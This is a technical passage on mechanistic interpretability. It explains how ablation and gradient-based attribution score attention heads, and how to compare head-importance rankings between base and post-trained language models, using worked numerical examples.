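McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured such compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. For each of 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays, they replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on 15 other prompts in turn. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the ablated layer's direct effect and the compensation explained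 92% of the variance across prompts.

Part of the compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the most likely token, but lowered it less once the earlier attention layer was removed. The attention response was larger in early layers, while at layer 23 nearly all the compensation came from MLP layers. An earlier explanation attributed backup behaviour to dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a model trained without it.

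These figures are for whole layers, but Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several model families, using text like that used for pretraining. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but its size varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda found that the rescaling described above made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, a figure they call directional rather than precise. A few MLP neurons often accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested.

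Some self-repair may be a side effect of ablation. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but began to doubt this after finding that rescaling alone produces part of the effect. They also argue that self-repair does limited harm to circuit searches, which only need to determine whether a head matters. The most important heads stand out even if their scores are too low. Self-repair can distort a before-and-after comparison more, because the comparison relies on the size of the scores and the amount of repair may differ between the two models.

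One safeguard is to also measure the direct effect, by holding all later components at their outputs from the intact run. In the example, this gives 2.0 in both models, which shows that the head's direct contribution hasn't changed. The direct effect cannot replace ablation because it leaves out everything a head contributes through later layers. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. If ablation importance rises while the direct effect stays the same, the change is probably in how later components use the head's output or compensate for its loss.

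### One head or a group

Removing heads together can expose a backup. Call the head in the example A and its backup B. In the base model, removing A costs 0.5, removing B costs nothing because it is idle while A works, and removing both costs 2.0. The difference between the joint loss and the sum of the separate losses is the interaction:

$$\Delta(A,B)-\Delta(A)-\Delta(B)=2.0-0.5-0=1.5$$

In the post-trained model, the three losses are 2.0, 0 and 2.0, and the interaction is zero. The joint loss is the same in both models, so the difference is that the post-trained model no longer has the backup.

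The interaction can also be negative. If head A writes information that head B must read, removing either one may reduce performance by 2.0. Removing both still reduces it by 2.0, because removing one already stops B from using A's information. Adding the single-head scores would give 4.0, so measuring a group's importance requires ablating the whole group.

The right group is hard to find because there are so many candidates. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs and about $3\times10^{23}$ sets of ten. A greedy search avoids testing most of them. It removes the head with the largest single score, scores the remaining heads with that one still missing, and repeats. In the base model, B's score would jump from 0 to 1.5 once A was gone, so scoring the heads once more after removing a particular head can reveal its backups. The search would fail if two heads replaced each other perfectly,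 since both would score zero at the start. McGrath and colleagues note that compensation is usually incomplete, so removing one of the heads should usually still have some effect.

The choice of operator also matters more in group ablation, because each extra replacement can add spoofing. Li and Janson tested an extreme case by keeping a small circuit in GPT-2 small and ablating everything else. With 1,000 connections kept, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 62% lower than the best under mean ablation and 88% lower than the best under resampling. How complete a circuit appears therefore depends partly on the replacement values, so a comparison between selected heads and random sets of heads should use the same operator for both.

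### Learned gates

Gradient descent can search for a set of heads without testing sets one by one. Voita and colleagues did this with the gates on their translation model's heads. Each gate $g_h$ lies between 0 (closed) and 1 (open), and the objective is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{translation}}+\lambda\sum_h\big(1-P(g_h=0)\big)$$

The sum is the expected number of open gates, and a larger $\lambda$ closes more of them. A count of open gates has no useful gradient, so each gate is a random variable, sampled anew for every batch, and training adjusts its distribution. Nearly every gate ended up almost always open or closed. But training also changed the encoder's weights, so the remaining heads belong to a new model, and the method can't score the heads of an existing checkpoint.

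*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) freezes all the weights and trains only the gates, one number per head, to predict the next token in a set of example texts. A gate may stay open because the head helps or because closing it makes no difference. To tell these cases apart, the gates are fitted three times. The first fit has no penalty, and the other two start from its result. The second gently pushes all gates towards 1, giving $G^+$, and the third pushes them towards 0, giving $G^-$.

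| Type of head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating: the model does worse without it | high | high | $G^-$ |
| Interfering: the model does better without it | low | low | $1-G^+$ |
| Irrelevant: no clear difference | high | low | $G^+(1-G^-)$ |

A head with gates of 0.97 and 0.04 has an irrelevance score of 0.97 × 0.96, or about 0.93. When Nam and colleagues switched off individual heads in order of their scores, the probability of the correct text fell, rose or stayed about the same, as expected from the heads' type. The method needs no corrupted prompts and works on long answers with many steps. But closing a gate is a zero ablation, so the objection about abnormal activations applies here too.

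The result depends on the random seed, which is the larger problem for comparing models. Nam and colleagues repeated the fits with ten seeds for Llama-3.2-3B and its instruct version, among other models. The table gives the percentage of heads with a facilitation score of at least 0.5.

| Task | Base, in every seed | Base, in at least one seed | Instruct, in every seed | Instruct, in at least one seed |
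|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.5 | 67.9 | 0.7 | 72.8 |
| Common sense | 4.5 | 75.4 | 3.0 | 68.2 |
| Mathematics | 24.6 | 75.1 | 18.3 | 74.4 |

On the syntax task, about two thirds of the base model's heads look helpful in at least one of ten fits, but hardly any do in all ten. Nam and colleagues conclude that the model contains many different sets of heads that are each sufficient for the task, and that a single fit finds only one. If a head's gate is open in the post-trained model and closed in the base model, the difference may therefore come from the seed. Fitting the gates on both models with several seeds, then comparing how often each gate stays open, reduces the risk of mistaking such a difference for an effect of post-training.

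### What each method costs

The table gives the number of forward passes needed for one model with 1,024 heads and 300 test prompts. Comparing two models doubles that number. Each prompt run through the model counts as one forward pass, even though hardware can process many prompts at once.

| Method | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Zero or mean ablation of every head separately | 307,500 |
| Resample ablation of every head, 15 replacements per prompt | 4.6 million |
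| Optimal ablation of every head | up to 20.5 million to fit the constants, plus 307,500 to score the heads |
| One chosen group of heads | 600 |
| Greedy search for ten heads with zero or mean ablation | 3.1 million |
| Every pair of heads with zero or mean ablation | 157 million |
| Learned gates, three fits | 30,000 |
| Learned gates, ten seeds | 300,000 |

Zero ablation takes 300 passes through the intact model and another 300 for each head. Mean ablation takes the same number if the averages come from the intact passes, while a separate reference set adds one pass per prompt. The figure for optimal ablation follows the settings in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods. Each fit starts from the mean and runs for up to 1,000 steps with 20 prompts per step, so it takes up to 20,000 passes per head, plus validation passes. It stops early if the loss on validation prompts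 no longer improves.

Nam and colleagues report that fitting the gates takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. The figures for gates assume, for illustration, 500 steps of 20 prompts per fit. Fitting gates or optimal constants requires a backward pass for every forward pass, which roughly doubles the compute when the weights are frozen. The compute needed to fit the gates barely depends on the number of heads, because every step adjusts all the gates at once.

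For single-head ablation, a program can save the residual stream from the intact run and start each ablated run at the removed head's layer, which cuts the computation by about half. Scoring heads by generated answers takes much more computation, because the model needs another pass for every token. With 1,000-token answers, ablating each of a model's 1,024 heads separately on 300 problems means generating about 307 million tokens.

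## Scoring heads with gradients

Ablation needs separate forward passes for every head, while gradients give an estimate for all heads from one forward and one backward pass per prompt. The backward pass, which is also used in training, starts from the loss and works back through the layers, calculating how fast the loss would change with each intermediate vector, including every head's output. Scoring leaves the weights unchanged. The estimate can be inaccurate because a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to a head's output, while ablation makes a large one.

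### From ablation to a derivative

Let $z$ be the vector that a head adds to the residual stream, and let $\mathcal L(z)$ be the loss as a function of that vector, with the prompt fixed and all later layers free to respond. A Taylor expansion gives the effect of replacing $z$ with $z'$:

$$\mathcal L(z')-\mathcal L(z)=(z'-z)^{\mathsf T}\nabla_z\mathcal L(z)+\tfrac12(z'-z)^{\mathsf T}H\,(z'-z)+\dots$$

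Here $\nabla_z\mathcal L$ is the gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The first-order estimate keeps only the first term on the right. One backward pass gives the gradients for all heads, after which each head needs only a dot product summed over token positions. The choice of $z'$ determines whether the estimate approximates zero, mean or resample ablation.

The head that copied "apple" in the earlier example had an output of (1.82, 0.09). Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to this output is (−0.5, 0.2). Zeroing the head changes its output by (−1.82, −0.09), so the estimated change in loss is 0.91 − 0.018, a rise of about 0.89. The estimate is less reliable for larger changes in output, because doubling the change doubles the estimate but quadruples the second-order term it leaves out.

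### Head output times gradient

Michel and colleagues multiply each head's output by a gate $\xi_h$, which equals one in the intact model, and measure how sensitive the loss is to that gate:

$$I_h=\mathbb E_x\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal L(x)}{\partial\xi_h}\right|=\mathbb E_x\left|z_h(x)^{\mathsf T}\nabla_{z_h}\mathcal L(x)\right|$$

Closing the gate is zero ablation, so $I_h$ is the size of the first-order estimate of its effect, averaged over prompts. Like zero ablation, the score can rise just because the head's average output has grown. When Michel and colleagues removed many heads at once, ranking them by this score gave better results than ranking them by the measured effect of removing each head alone. This shows the score is useful for pruning, but not that it closely matches single-head ablation.

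Normalising the head scores in each layer, by dividing them by the square root of the sum of their squares, can distort a before-and-after comparison. Suppose a layer has two heads with raw scores of 3 and 4, which become 0.60 and 0.80 after normalisation. If training raises the second score to 7, the normalised scores become 0.39 and 0.92. The first head seems to have lost a third of its importance, although its raw score hasn't changed. Comparing raw scores avoids this problem.

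### Attention matrix times gradient

Zhao and colleagues start from the attention matrix $A_h$, which holds the weights $a_{ij}$. Their printed formula, for $N$ prompts, is

$$AL_h=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}A_h^{\mathsf T}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L(x_n)}{\partial A_h}$$

Multiplying two matrices gives another matrix, so a further step has to turn it into one number. The natural choice is to multiply matching entries and add up the products. On this reading, the score is closely related to the previous one. A head's output is $z_i=\sum_j a_{ij}x_jW_VW_O$, so

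$$\sum_j a_{ij}\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial a_{ij}}=\sum_j a_{ij}\,(x_jW_VW_O)^{\mathsf T}\nabla_{z_i}\mathcal L=z_i^{\mathsf T}\nabla_{z_i}\mathcal L$$

Both methods therefore compute the same number for each prompt, and neither measures where the head attends. The difference is that Zhao and colleagues' formula doesn't take an absolute value. Their text mentions "the absolute values of attention scores", but softmax weights are never negative, so this changes nothing, and any minus sign comes from the gradient.

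Without an absolute value, a helpful head has a negative score, because removing it would raise the loss. Scores with opposite signs also cancel, as in this invented example with two prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Signed mean | Mean of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 |
| After fine-tuning | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The signed mean has risen even though the head now helps less on the first prompt and does as much harm as before on the second, so a higher score doesn't show that training activated the head. Michel and colleagues call the absolute value "crucial" because it prevents positive and negative scores from canceling across examples. But it also hides whether a head helps or harms, and it stops random fluctuations from averaging out, so a head with no consistent effect still gets a positive score. It is best to report both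 the signed mean and the mean absolute value.

### Attribution patching and its edge version

Attribution patching applies the Taylor estimate to a clean prompt $x$ and a corrupted prompt $x'$. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the score as

$$\hat c_h=\mathbb E_{x,x'}\left|\big(z_h(x')-z_h(x)\big)^{\mathsf T}\nabla_{z_h}\mathcal L(x)\right|$$

Scoring heads with gradients takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, however many heads the model has. For 300 pairs, that is 900 passes. Ablating each of 1,024 heads separately would take about 340 times as many.

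Edge attribution patching (EAP) splits a head's score among the later components that receive its output. Since the residual stream is a sum, the head's output is one term in the input of every later component $v$. EAP scores each of these connections, or edges, by multiplying the change in the head's output by the gradient at the input of $v$. By the chain rule, the signed scores of all edges leaving a head sum to its attribution-patching estimate for that prompt pair. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports that GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges.

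Scores can also cancel between token positions within a single prompt. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, using GPT-2 small and the sentences about Mary and John. They ranked the edges twice, once by adding up the absolute scores over positions, and once by adding up the signed scores and then taking the absolute value. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%. Lists made with the same method on different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%.

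Summing absolute values across positions creates a different bias, because many small effects can outweigh one large effect. When Haklay and colleagues used the largest value across positions instead of the sum, the top 1% changed by 17.5%. This bias matters if each model processes its own answers, because a longer answer adds more terms to the sum.

### Why a confident model can seem to need its heads less

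Suppose a model chooses between two answers. The probability of the right one is $p=1/(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the logit difference, or margin. A head adds 6 to this margin in both the base and the post-trained model. It raises the margin from −5 to 1 in the base model and from 2 to 8 in the post-trained model.

| Performance measure | Base, ablation | Base, gradient | Post-trained, ablation | Post-trained, gradient |
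|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Probability | 0.72 | 1.18 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Log-probability | 4.69 | 1.61 | 0.13 | 0.002 |

The gradient of the probability with respect to the margin is $p(1-p)$. In the base model, this is about 0.197 at a margin of 1. Multiplying it by 6 gives 1.18, which is more than a probability can change. In the post-trained model, the gradient at a margin of 8 is only 0.0003 because the probability is already close to one.

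On the probability scale, the head's importance falls sixfold, from 0.72 to 0.12, because the fine-tuned model would mostly choose the right answer even without it. The gradient estimate of that importance falls nearly 600-fold. A researcher who relied on the estimate would report that fine-tuning had made the head irrelevant, although the head adds as much to the margin as before.

Using the logit difference as the measure removes this error. Kramár and colleagues point out that the logit difference is linear in the final logits, so it may favour attribution patching more than the log-probability they used. But responses can also flatten inside the model. If a later head already puts almost all of its attention on one token, a small change in its query has hardly any effect, while a large change could redirect its attention.

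### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean state. If the margin in the example moves from its value without the head to its value with it in equal steps, the estimates for the probability are:

| Method | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Gradient at the intact model only | 1.18 | 0.002 |
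| Average of the gradients at the two ends | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | 0.75 | 0.10 |

Hanna and colleagues combined this idea with EAP and called the result EAP-IG. It produces a score per head as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted and the clean prompt, and save the outputs $z'_u$ and $z_u$ of every component $u$.
2. Blend the token embeddings of the two prompts, $e'$ and $e$, into $e^{(k)}=e'+\frac{k}{m}(e-e')$ for $k=1,\dots,m$. With $m=5$, the blends contain 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the clean prompt. The two prompts need the same number of tokens.
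3. Run the model on each blend, compute the loss and save the gradient at the input of every component.
4. Average these gradients over the blends and score each edge from $u$ to $v$:

$$\hat g(u,v)=(z'_u-z_u)^{\mathsf T}\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{v}\mathcal L\big(e^{(k)}\big)$$

5. Average each edge's score over all prompt pairs.
6. Add up the absolute scores of the edges that leave a head: $S_h=\sum_v|\hat g(h,v)|$.

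The last step also counts effects that cancel. If a head has two outgoing edges with scores of 2 and −1.5, $S_h$ is 3.5, although replacing the head's output should change the loss by only 0.5. Reporting the signed sum as well helps. Early heads have more outgoing edges than late ones, so $S_h$ is better for comparing the same head in two models than for comparing heads in different layers.

The last blend is the clean prompt, so five steps take six forward and five backward passes per prompt pair, or 3,300 passes for 300 pairs. Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 steps on three tasks. Two steps were too few for one task, but results barely changed beyond that, and they settled on five. Averaging the gradients at the two ends worked about as well on five of their six tasks.

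EAP-IG can also use KL divergence as its measure, unlike plain EAP, which takes its gradient only on the clean prompt. There, the model's output distribution matches the reference, so the divergence and its gradient are both zero. EAP-IG's blended prompts produce different outputs and therefore useful gradients.

More steps don't guarantee the right score for a single edge. In the example, only one head's contribution moved, but blending the embeddings changes all components at once. EAP-IG also gives every step the same weight, even if a head's output changes little in some steps and a lot in others. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduces CEAP, which weights each gradient by how far the activation moved in that step. Suppose an activation changes by 0.1 in the first of two steps and by 0.9 in the second, and the gradients are 3 and 0.5.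 EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1 by the average gradient, which gives 1.75. CEAP gives 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.75.

### How well gradient scores agree with interventions

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG with activation patching of every edge in GPT-2 small. On each of six tasks, EAP-IG scores correlated above 0.8 with the measured effects, more strongly than EAP scores did. But this correlation depends heavily on a few edges with large effects. In rankings of all edges, EAP agreed better with activation patching, and EAP-IG had the advantage only among roughly the top 50. EAP-IG is therefore better suited to finding the most important edges than to ranking all of them, and the order of its lower scores means little.

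They also tested circuits, which are small sets of edges meant to carry out a task. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit receives corrupted inputs. On the sentences about Mary and John, circuits from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while those from activation patching soon exceeded 0.8. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a much larger gap between EAP-IG and ACDC, an automated search that tests edges by direct intervention, on another task in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. At the same circuit size, EAP-IG circuits kept 2–15% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models, compared with 79–99% for ACDC circuits. EAP-IG needed many more edges to reach similar faithfulness.

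Kramár and colleagues looked for important components that attribution patching misses in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They traced the misses to two causes. One is the saturated attention described above, which mainly affected the scores for queries and keys. They fixed most of these cases by recomputing the softmax with the replaced query or key and using the gradient only from there on, which took less compute than two extra forward passes.

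The other cause is cancellation between a head's direct effect and its effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the results. This requires a backward pass for every layer, and it helps less when the scores already average over many prompts.

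Self-repair can cause the opposite error, where the gradient overstates a head's importance. The gradient describes only small changes, so it may not reflect a backup head that becomes active only once another head's output is almost gone. In the earlier example of a backup, the gradient could give an importance of 2.0 for a head whose removal has an effect of only 0.5.

Despite these errors, attribution patching found the most important components with fewer forward passes than any other shortcut Kramár and colleagues tried, though they tested only a few kinds of prompts. They recommend using it as a first filter, then applying activation patching to the top candidates. The second step catches heads whose scores are too high, but it misses heads whose scores are too low, because those are never patched. In a before-and-after study, a head whose score is too low in the base model but accurate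 in the post-trained model would look newly important. Researchers should therefore combine the top heads from both models into one list and patch all of them in both. Patching 100 heads on 300 prompts takes about 30,000 forward passes per model. Patching random groups of the remaining components can then put an upper limit on the size of any missed effect.

The performance measure can matter more than the details of the gradient method. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, studied words whose translation depends on an earlier sentence. They forced a head to put 99% of its attention on a chosen token, rather than ablating it, and measured how much the model's accuracy changed. They then tested whether gradients on the attention weights could predict which interventions would help. They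 scored these predictions by average precision, which is 1 when all the helpful interventions rank above the rest.

When the loss was the negative log-likelihood of the correct word, average precision was below 0.04 in six of seven tests. A loss that compared the correct word with the wrong alternatives raised it to between 0.45 and 0.68. On the task with two names, a similar contrastive loss gave a correlation of 0.67 between gradients and measured effects.

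Maka and colleagues set the better loss to zero whenever the model already prefers the correct word, so only mistakes contribute to the score. This is a drawback when comparing two models, because a post-trained model that makes fewer mistakes than its base model would be scored on fewer, and probably harder, examples. Using the contrastive loss without this cut-off avoids the problem.

Gradients on single examples were also unreliable. As Maka and colleagues raised a head's attention weight from 0.01 to 0.99, the gradient on individual examples sometimes changed sign, while the average over many examples changed steadily.

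### How much EAP-IG results vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much a circuit changes with the sample of prompts. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruct version on three simple language tasks. For each, they drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original prompts with replacement and reran EAP-IG on each dataset. They compared the circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number in either circuit. The average was 0.56, about the same as for two 25-edge circuits that share 18 edges. Llama's circuits varied more than GPT-2 small's, but the instruct version was about as unstable as its base model.

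Settings can matter even more. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the method on the instruct model and compared each resulting circuit with the most typical one. On the task with two names, the circuit from the version that averages the gradients at the two ends had a Jaccard index of 0.071 with the most typical circuit. The two circuits had 9 and 6 edges, so they shared only one.

These figures probably overstate how unstable the scores themselves are. All seven circuits for this task had only 3 to 12 edges, so swapping one or two changes the index a lot. The circuits were also poor, giving a different answer from the full model on 69–82% of the prompts. And a small change in score can move an edge across the threshold for inclusion, which affects the Jaccard index as much as losing the most important edge. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a stable core of edges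 even though minor edges change. For comparing heads, the scores are more informative than a list of the heads in the circuit.

The scores vary a lot between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues patched every edge directly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, it often exceeded the mean. If a head's score varies this much, with a standard deviation equal to its mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. With separate prompts for each model, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 14%, so a change of less than about 28% could easily be chance. Using the same prompts for both models usually reduces this error, because some prompts raise or lower the score in both.

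Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. CEAP, the method of Wu and colleagues, may make this threshold easier to reach. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts for each task and found that CEAP's circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

The two teams disagree about how rewording prompts affects circuits. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits from paraphrased prompts were fairly similar, with an average index of 0.80. Wu and colleagues found that different sentence templates activate different circuits. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups with almost no overlap. The choice of tasks may explain part of the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb-agreement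 prompts. But Wu and colleagues also found that circuits depended on the template in the other two tasks.

An average over several templates may hide a change that affects only one of them. Fine-tuning data often follow a few fixed formats, so a head's importance may rise in those formats and stay the same in others. Scoring the original and fine-tuned models on the same templates, with a separate score for each template, would reveal this.

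## Comparing two importance rankings

Scoring every head in both models produces two lists of about a thousand numbers each. Each summary figure measures only one aspect of how the lists compare, and two figures can seem to contradict each other. The table gives an invented example with eight heads. The first two columns of numbers show each head's share of the total importance in the base model and in the post-trained model.

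| Head | Base share | Post-trained share | Difference | Change score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.11 | −0.09 | −0.29 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.16 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| D | 0.11 | 0.20 | +0.09 | +0.29 |
| E | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.05 | −0.38 |
| F | 0.08 | 0.09 | +0.01 | +0.06 |
| G | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.43 |
| H | 0.02 | 0.10 | +0.08 | +0.67 |

### Putting both models on one scale

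Raw scores often differ in scale between the two models. Park and colleagues remove this difference by dividing each head's importance $I_h$ by the sum over all heads in the same model:

$$s_h=\frac{I_h}{\sum_k I_k}$$

This works for scores that cannot be negative, such as sums of absolute values. Signed scores can cancel, so their sum may be close to zero.

Shares also have a drawback. Because they always add up to one, an increase in one head's share lowers the others, even if their raw scores haven't changed. Suppose the raw scores in the base model are ten times the shares in the table, and training raises only head H, from 0.2 to 4.2. The total rises from 10 to 14, and head A's share falls from 0.30 to 0.21 although its raw score is still 3.0. The shares of all seven unchanged heads fall by the same proportion, 29%. When most heads' shares fall by a similar proportion in a real comparison,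 the raw scores of a few heads have probably grown, which can be checked by comparing the raw totals.

Noise in absolute scores doesn't average out, so the scores of hundreds of unimportant heads can add up to a sizeable part of the total. Fewer prompts mean more noise, which lowers the important heads' shares of that total. Both models therefore need the same number of prompts.

Dividing all of a model's scores by one number affects only differences, change scores and which heads pass a fixed threshold. Rank correlations, cosine similarity, lists of the top heads and measures of concentration stay the same. Dividing each layer's scores by that layer's total can change all of them.

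### Whether the heads keep their order

Spearman correlation compares the two orders. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, it depends only on $d_h$, the difference between a head's two ranks:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_h d_h^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Heads A, C and F keep their ranks. B, D and E each move by two places, G by one and H by three, so the squared differences add up to 22 and $\rho=1-132/504=0.74$.

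Kendall correlation compares the order of each pair of heads in the two models. Of the 28 pairs in the example, 21 keep their order and 7 swap. The result, (21 − 7)/28 = 0.50, is easy to interpret because it means that two heads picked at random keep their order three times out of four. Kendall values are usually lower than Spearman values for the same data, so the two can't be compared directly. If the scores come from circuits, both measures need a version that handles ties, because every head outside the circuit has a score of zero.

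Cosine similarity uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order:

$$\cos(s,s')=\frac{\sum_h s_h s'_h}{\sqrt{\sum_h s_h^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_h s_h'^2}}$$

The cosine similarity is 0.93 in the example, mainly because head A has a large share in both models. This overstates the agreement, because scores without negative values always point in roughly the same direction. Randomly shuffling the post-trained shares among the eight heads would still give 0.70 on average. Pearson correlation, which subtracts each table's mean first, gives 0.76, and would average zero under the same shuffling.

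Zhao and colleagues compared gradient scores at successive checkpoints of supervised fine-tuning and reported both a correlation and the mean squared error. The two measures can lead to different conclusions. If training doubled every score, for example, the correlation would be 1, but the mean squared error could be large.

A high rank correlation across all heads can hide a complete change in which heads are most important. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads, and after fine-tuning the ten least important become the ten most important while the others keep their order. The two top-ten lists have no heads in common, but the Spearman correlation is still 0.94 because the other 1,014 heads each move only ten places.

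The Spearman correlation can also be low when the important heads haven't changed rank. Most heads have scores close to zero, so tiny errors determine their order. If the 100 most important heads keep their exact ranks and the other 924 are reordered at random, the expected correlation is only 0.27.

One remedy is to compute the correlation only for heads near the top of either ranking. In the example, heads A, B, C and D are in the top three of at least one ranking, and their Spearman correlation is 0.20. Part of the drop from 0.74 comes from the selection, which includes heads that rank high in only one model. The 0.20 therefore means little unless it is compared with the same calculation for two rankings of a single model.

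### Whether the same heads come out on top

Top-k overlap is the number of heads that appear in both lists of the $k$ most important heads. In the example, the top three are A, B and C before fine-tuning and A, D and C afterwards, so the overlap is 2 of 3. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared heads by the number that appear in either list, which here gives 2/4, or 0.5. For two lists of equal length that share a fraction $f$ of their heads, the index equals $f/(2-f)$, which is lower than $f$ unless the lists are identical or share no heads.

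Two random lists of 50 heads from a model with 1,024 share about 2.4 heads on average (50 × 50/1,024), which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.025. They share seven or more less than 1% of the time. Longer lists overlap more by chance. *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence against prompts that trick a model into harmful answers, learns which heads to scale up or down. Random lists of the same length as its own would have a Jaccard index of 0.111. Across three runs with different random seeds, its lists had an average index of 0.583, which means that any two shared about 74% of their heads on average. The defence still rejected about 97% of attacks on average, so about a quarter of each list could change with little effect on the defence.

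The Jaccard index is also symmetric, so it doesn't show whether one list contains the other. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (Zhao, Yin and Durrett, 2025) compared heads that look up information in long texts. It found 129 such heads in a model fine-tuned on real questions and 74 in one fine-tuned on artificial symbols. About 82% of the 74 were also among the 129, but the Jaccard index would be only about 0.43, mostly because one list is much longer.

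The result can depend strongly on $k$. In the example, the overlap is 1 of 1, 1 of 2, 2 of 3 and 4 of 4, so plotting it against $k$ is more informative than reporting one value. Wu and colleagues plot the Jaccard index of their circuits against circuit size for this reason.

### Which heads changed, and by how much

The measures so far describe the two models as a whole. For individual heads, Park and colleagues use a symmetric change score:

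$$E_h=\frac{s_h^{\text{post}}-s_h^{\text{pre}}}{s_h^{\text{post}}+s_h^{\text{pre}}+\varepsilon}$$

The constant $\varepsilon$, set to $10^{-6}$, prevents division by zero. The score lies between −1 and 1 and depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two shares. It is 0.33 if the share doubles, 0.50 if it triples and 0.67 if it rises fivefold. The corresponding falls give the same numbers with a minus sign.

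Head H has the largest change score because its share rose fivefold, the largest increase relative to earlier importance. Head D gained the most share in absolute terms, 0.09 against 0.08 for H. Reporting both columns shows both kinds of change. The gains add up to 0.19, so 19% of the total importance moved from some heads to others.

Change scores are least reliable for heads with little importance. A head that rises from 0.0001 to 0.0005 also scores close to 0.67, although noise alone could cause that rise. Thresholds make the problem worse. Park and colleagues add up scores only within each model's circuit, so a head outside the base model's circuit has a share of exactly zero. If its share is 0.0001 after training, its change score is 0.99.

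When a training run has several checkpoints, Park and colleagues average each head's change score over all of them. A head with scores of 0, 0, 0 and 0.8 then gets the same average, 0.2, as a head that scores 0.2 at every checkpoint. The average describes all of training, so a claim about the final model needs the last checkpoint's score.

### How concentrated the importance is

Three further measures describe how unevenly a model spreads importance over its heads, whichever heads they are.

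- The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, is 0 if all heads have equal shares and close to 1 if one head has everything. With the shares sorted from smallest to largest and numbered $i=1,\dots,n$, it equals $\frac{2}{n}\sum_i i\,s_i-\frac{n+1}{n}$.
- The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean.
- Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. Fourth powers give extreme values great weight, so it mostly reflects whether a few heads stand far above the rest.

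| Measure | Base | Post-trained | Cut-off used by Zhao and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.4 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Kurtosis | 2.78 | 2.40 | 3 |

All three measures show that importance is spread slightly more evenly across heads in the example's post-trained model. They don't show that heads B and D swapped ranks, because swapping two heads' scores leaves every measure unchanged. Concentration can also fall because weak heads gained importance, dominant heads lost it, or the post-trained scores are noisier.

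Zhao and colleagues treat a distribution as concentrated if its Gini coefficient is above a cut-off, as variable if its coefficient of variation is, and as dominated by extreme values if its kurtosis is. These cut-offs are conventions, and they do not mark the same degree of unevenness. Scores that follow an exponential distribution, a common shape in which small values are frequent and large ones rare, have a Gini coefficient of 0.5, a coefficient of variation of 1 and a kurtosis of 9. Some software subtracts 3 from the kurtosis so that a normal distribution gives 0. The Gini coefficient assumes that no score is negative, but signed gradient scores can be.

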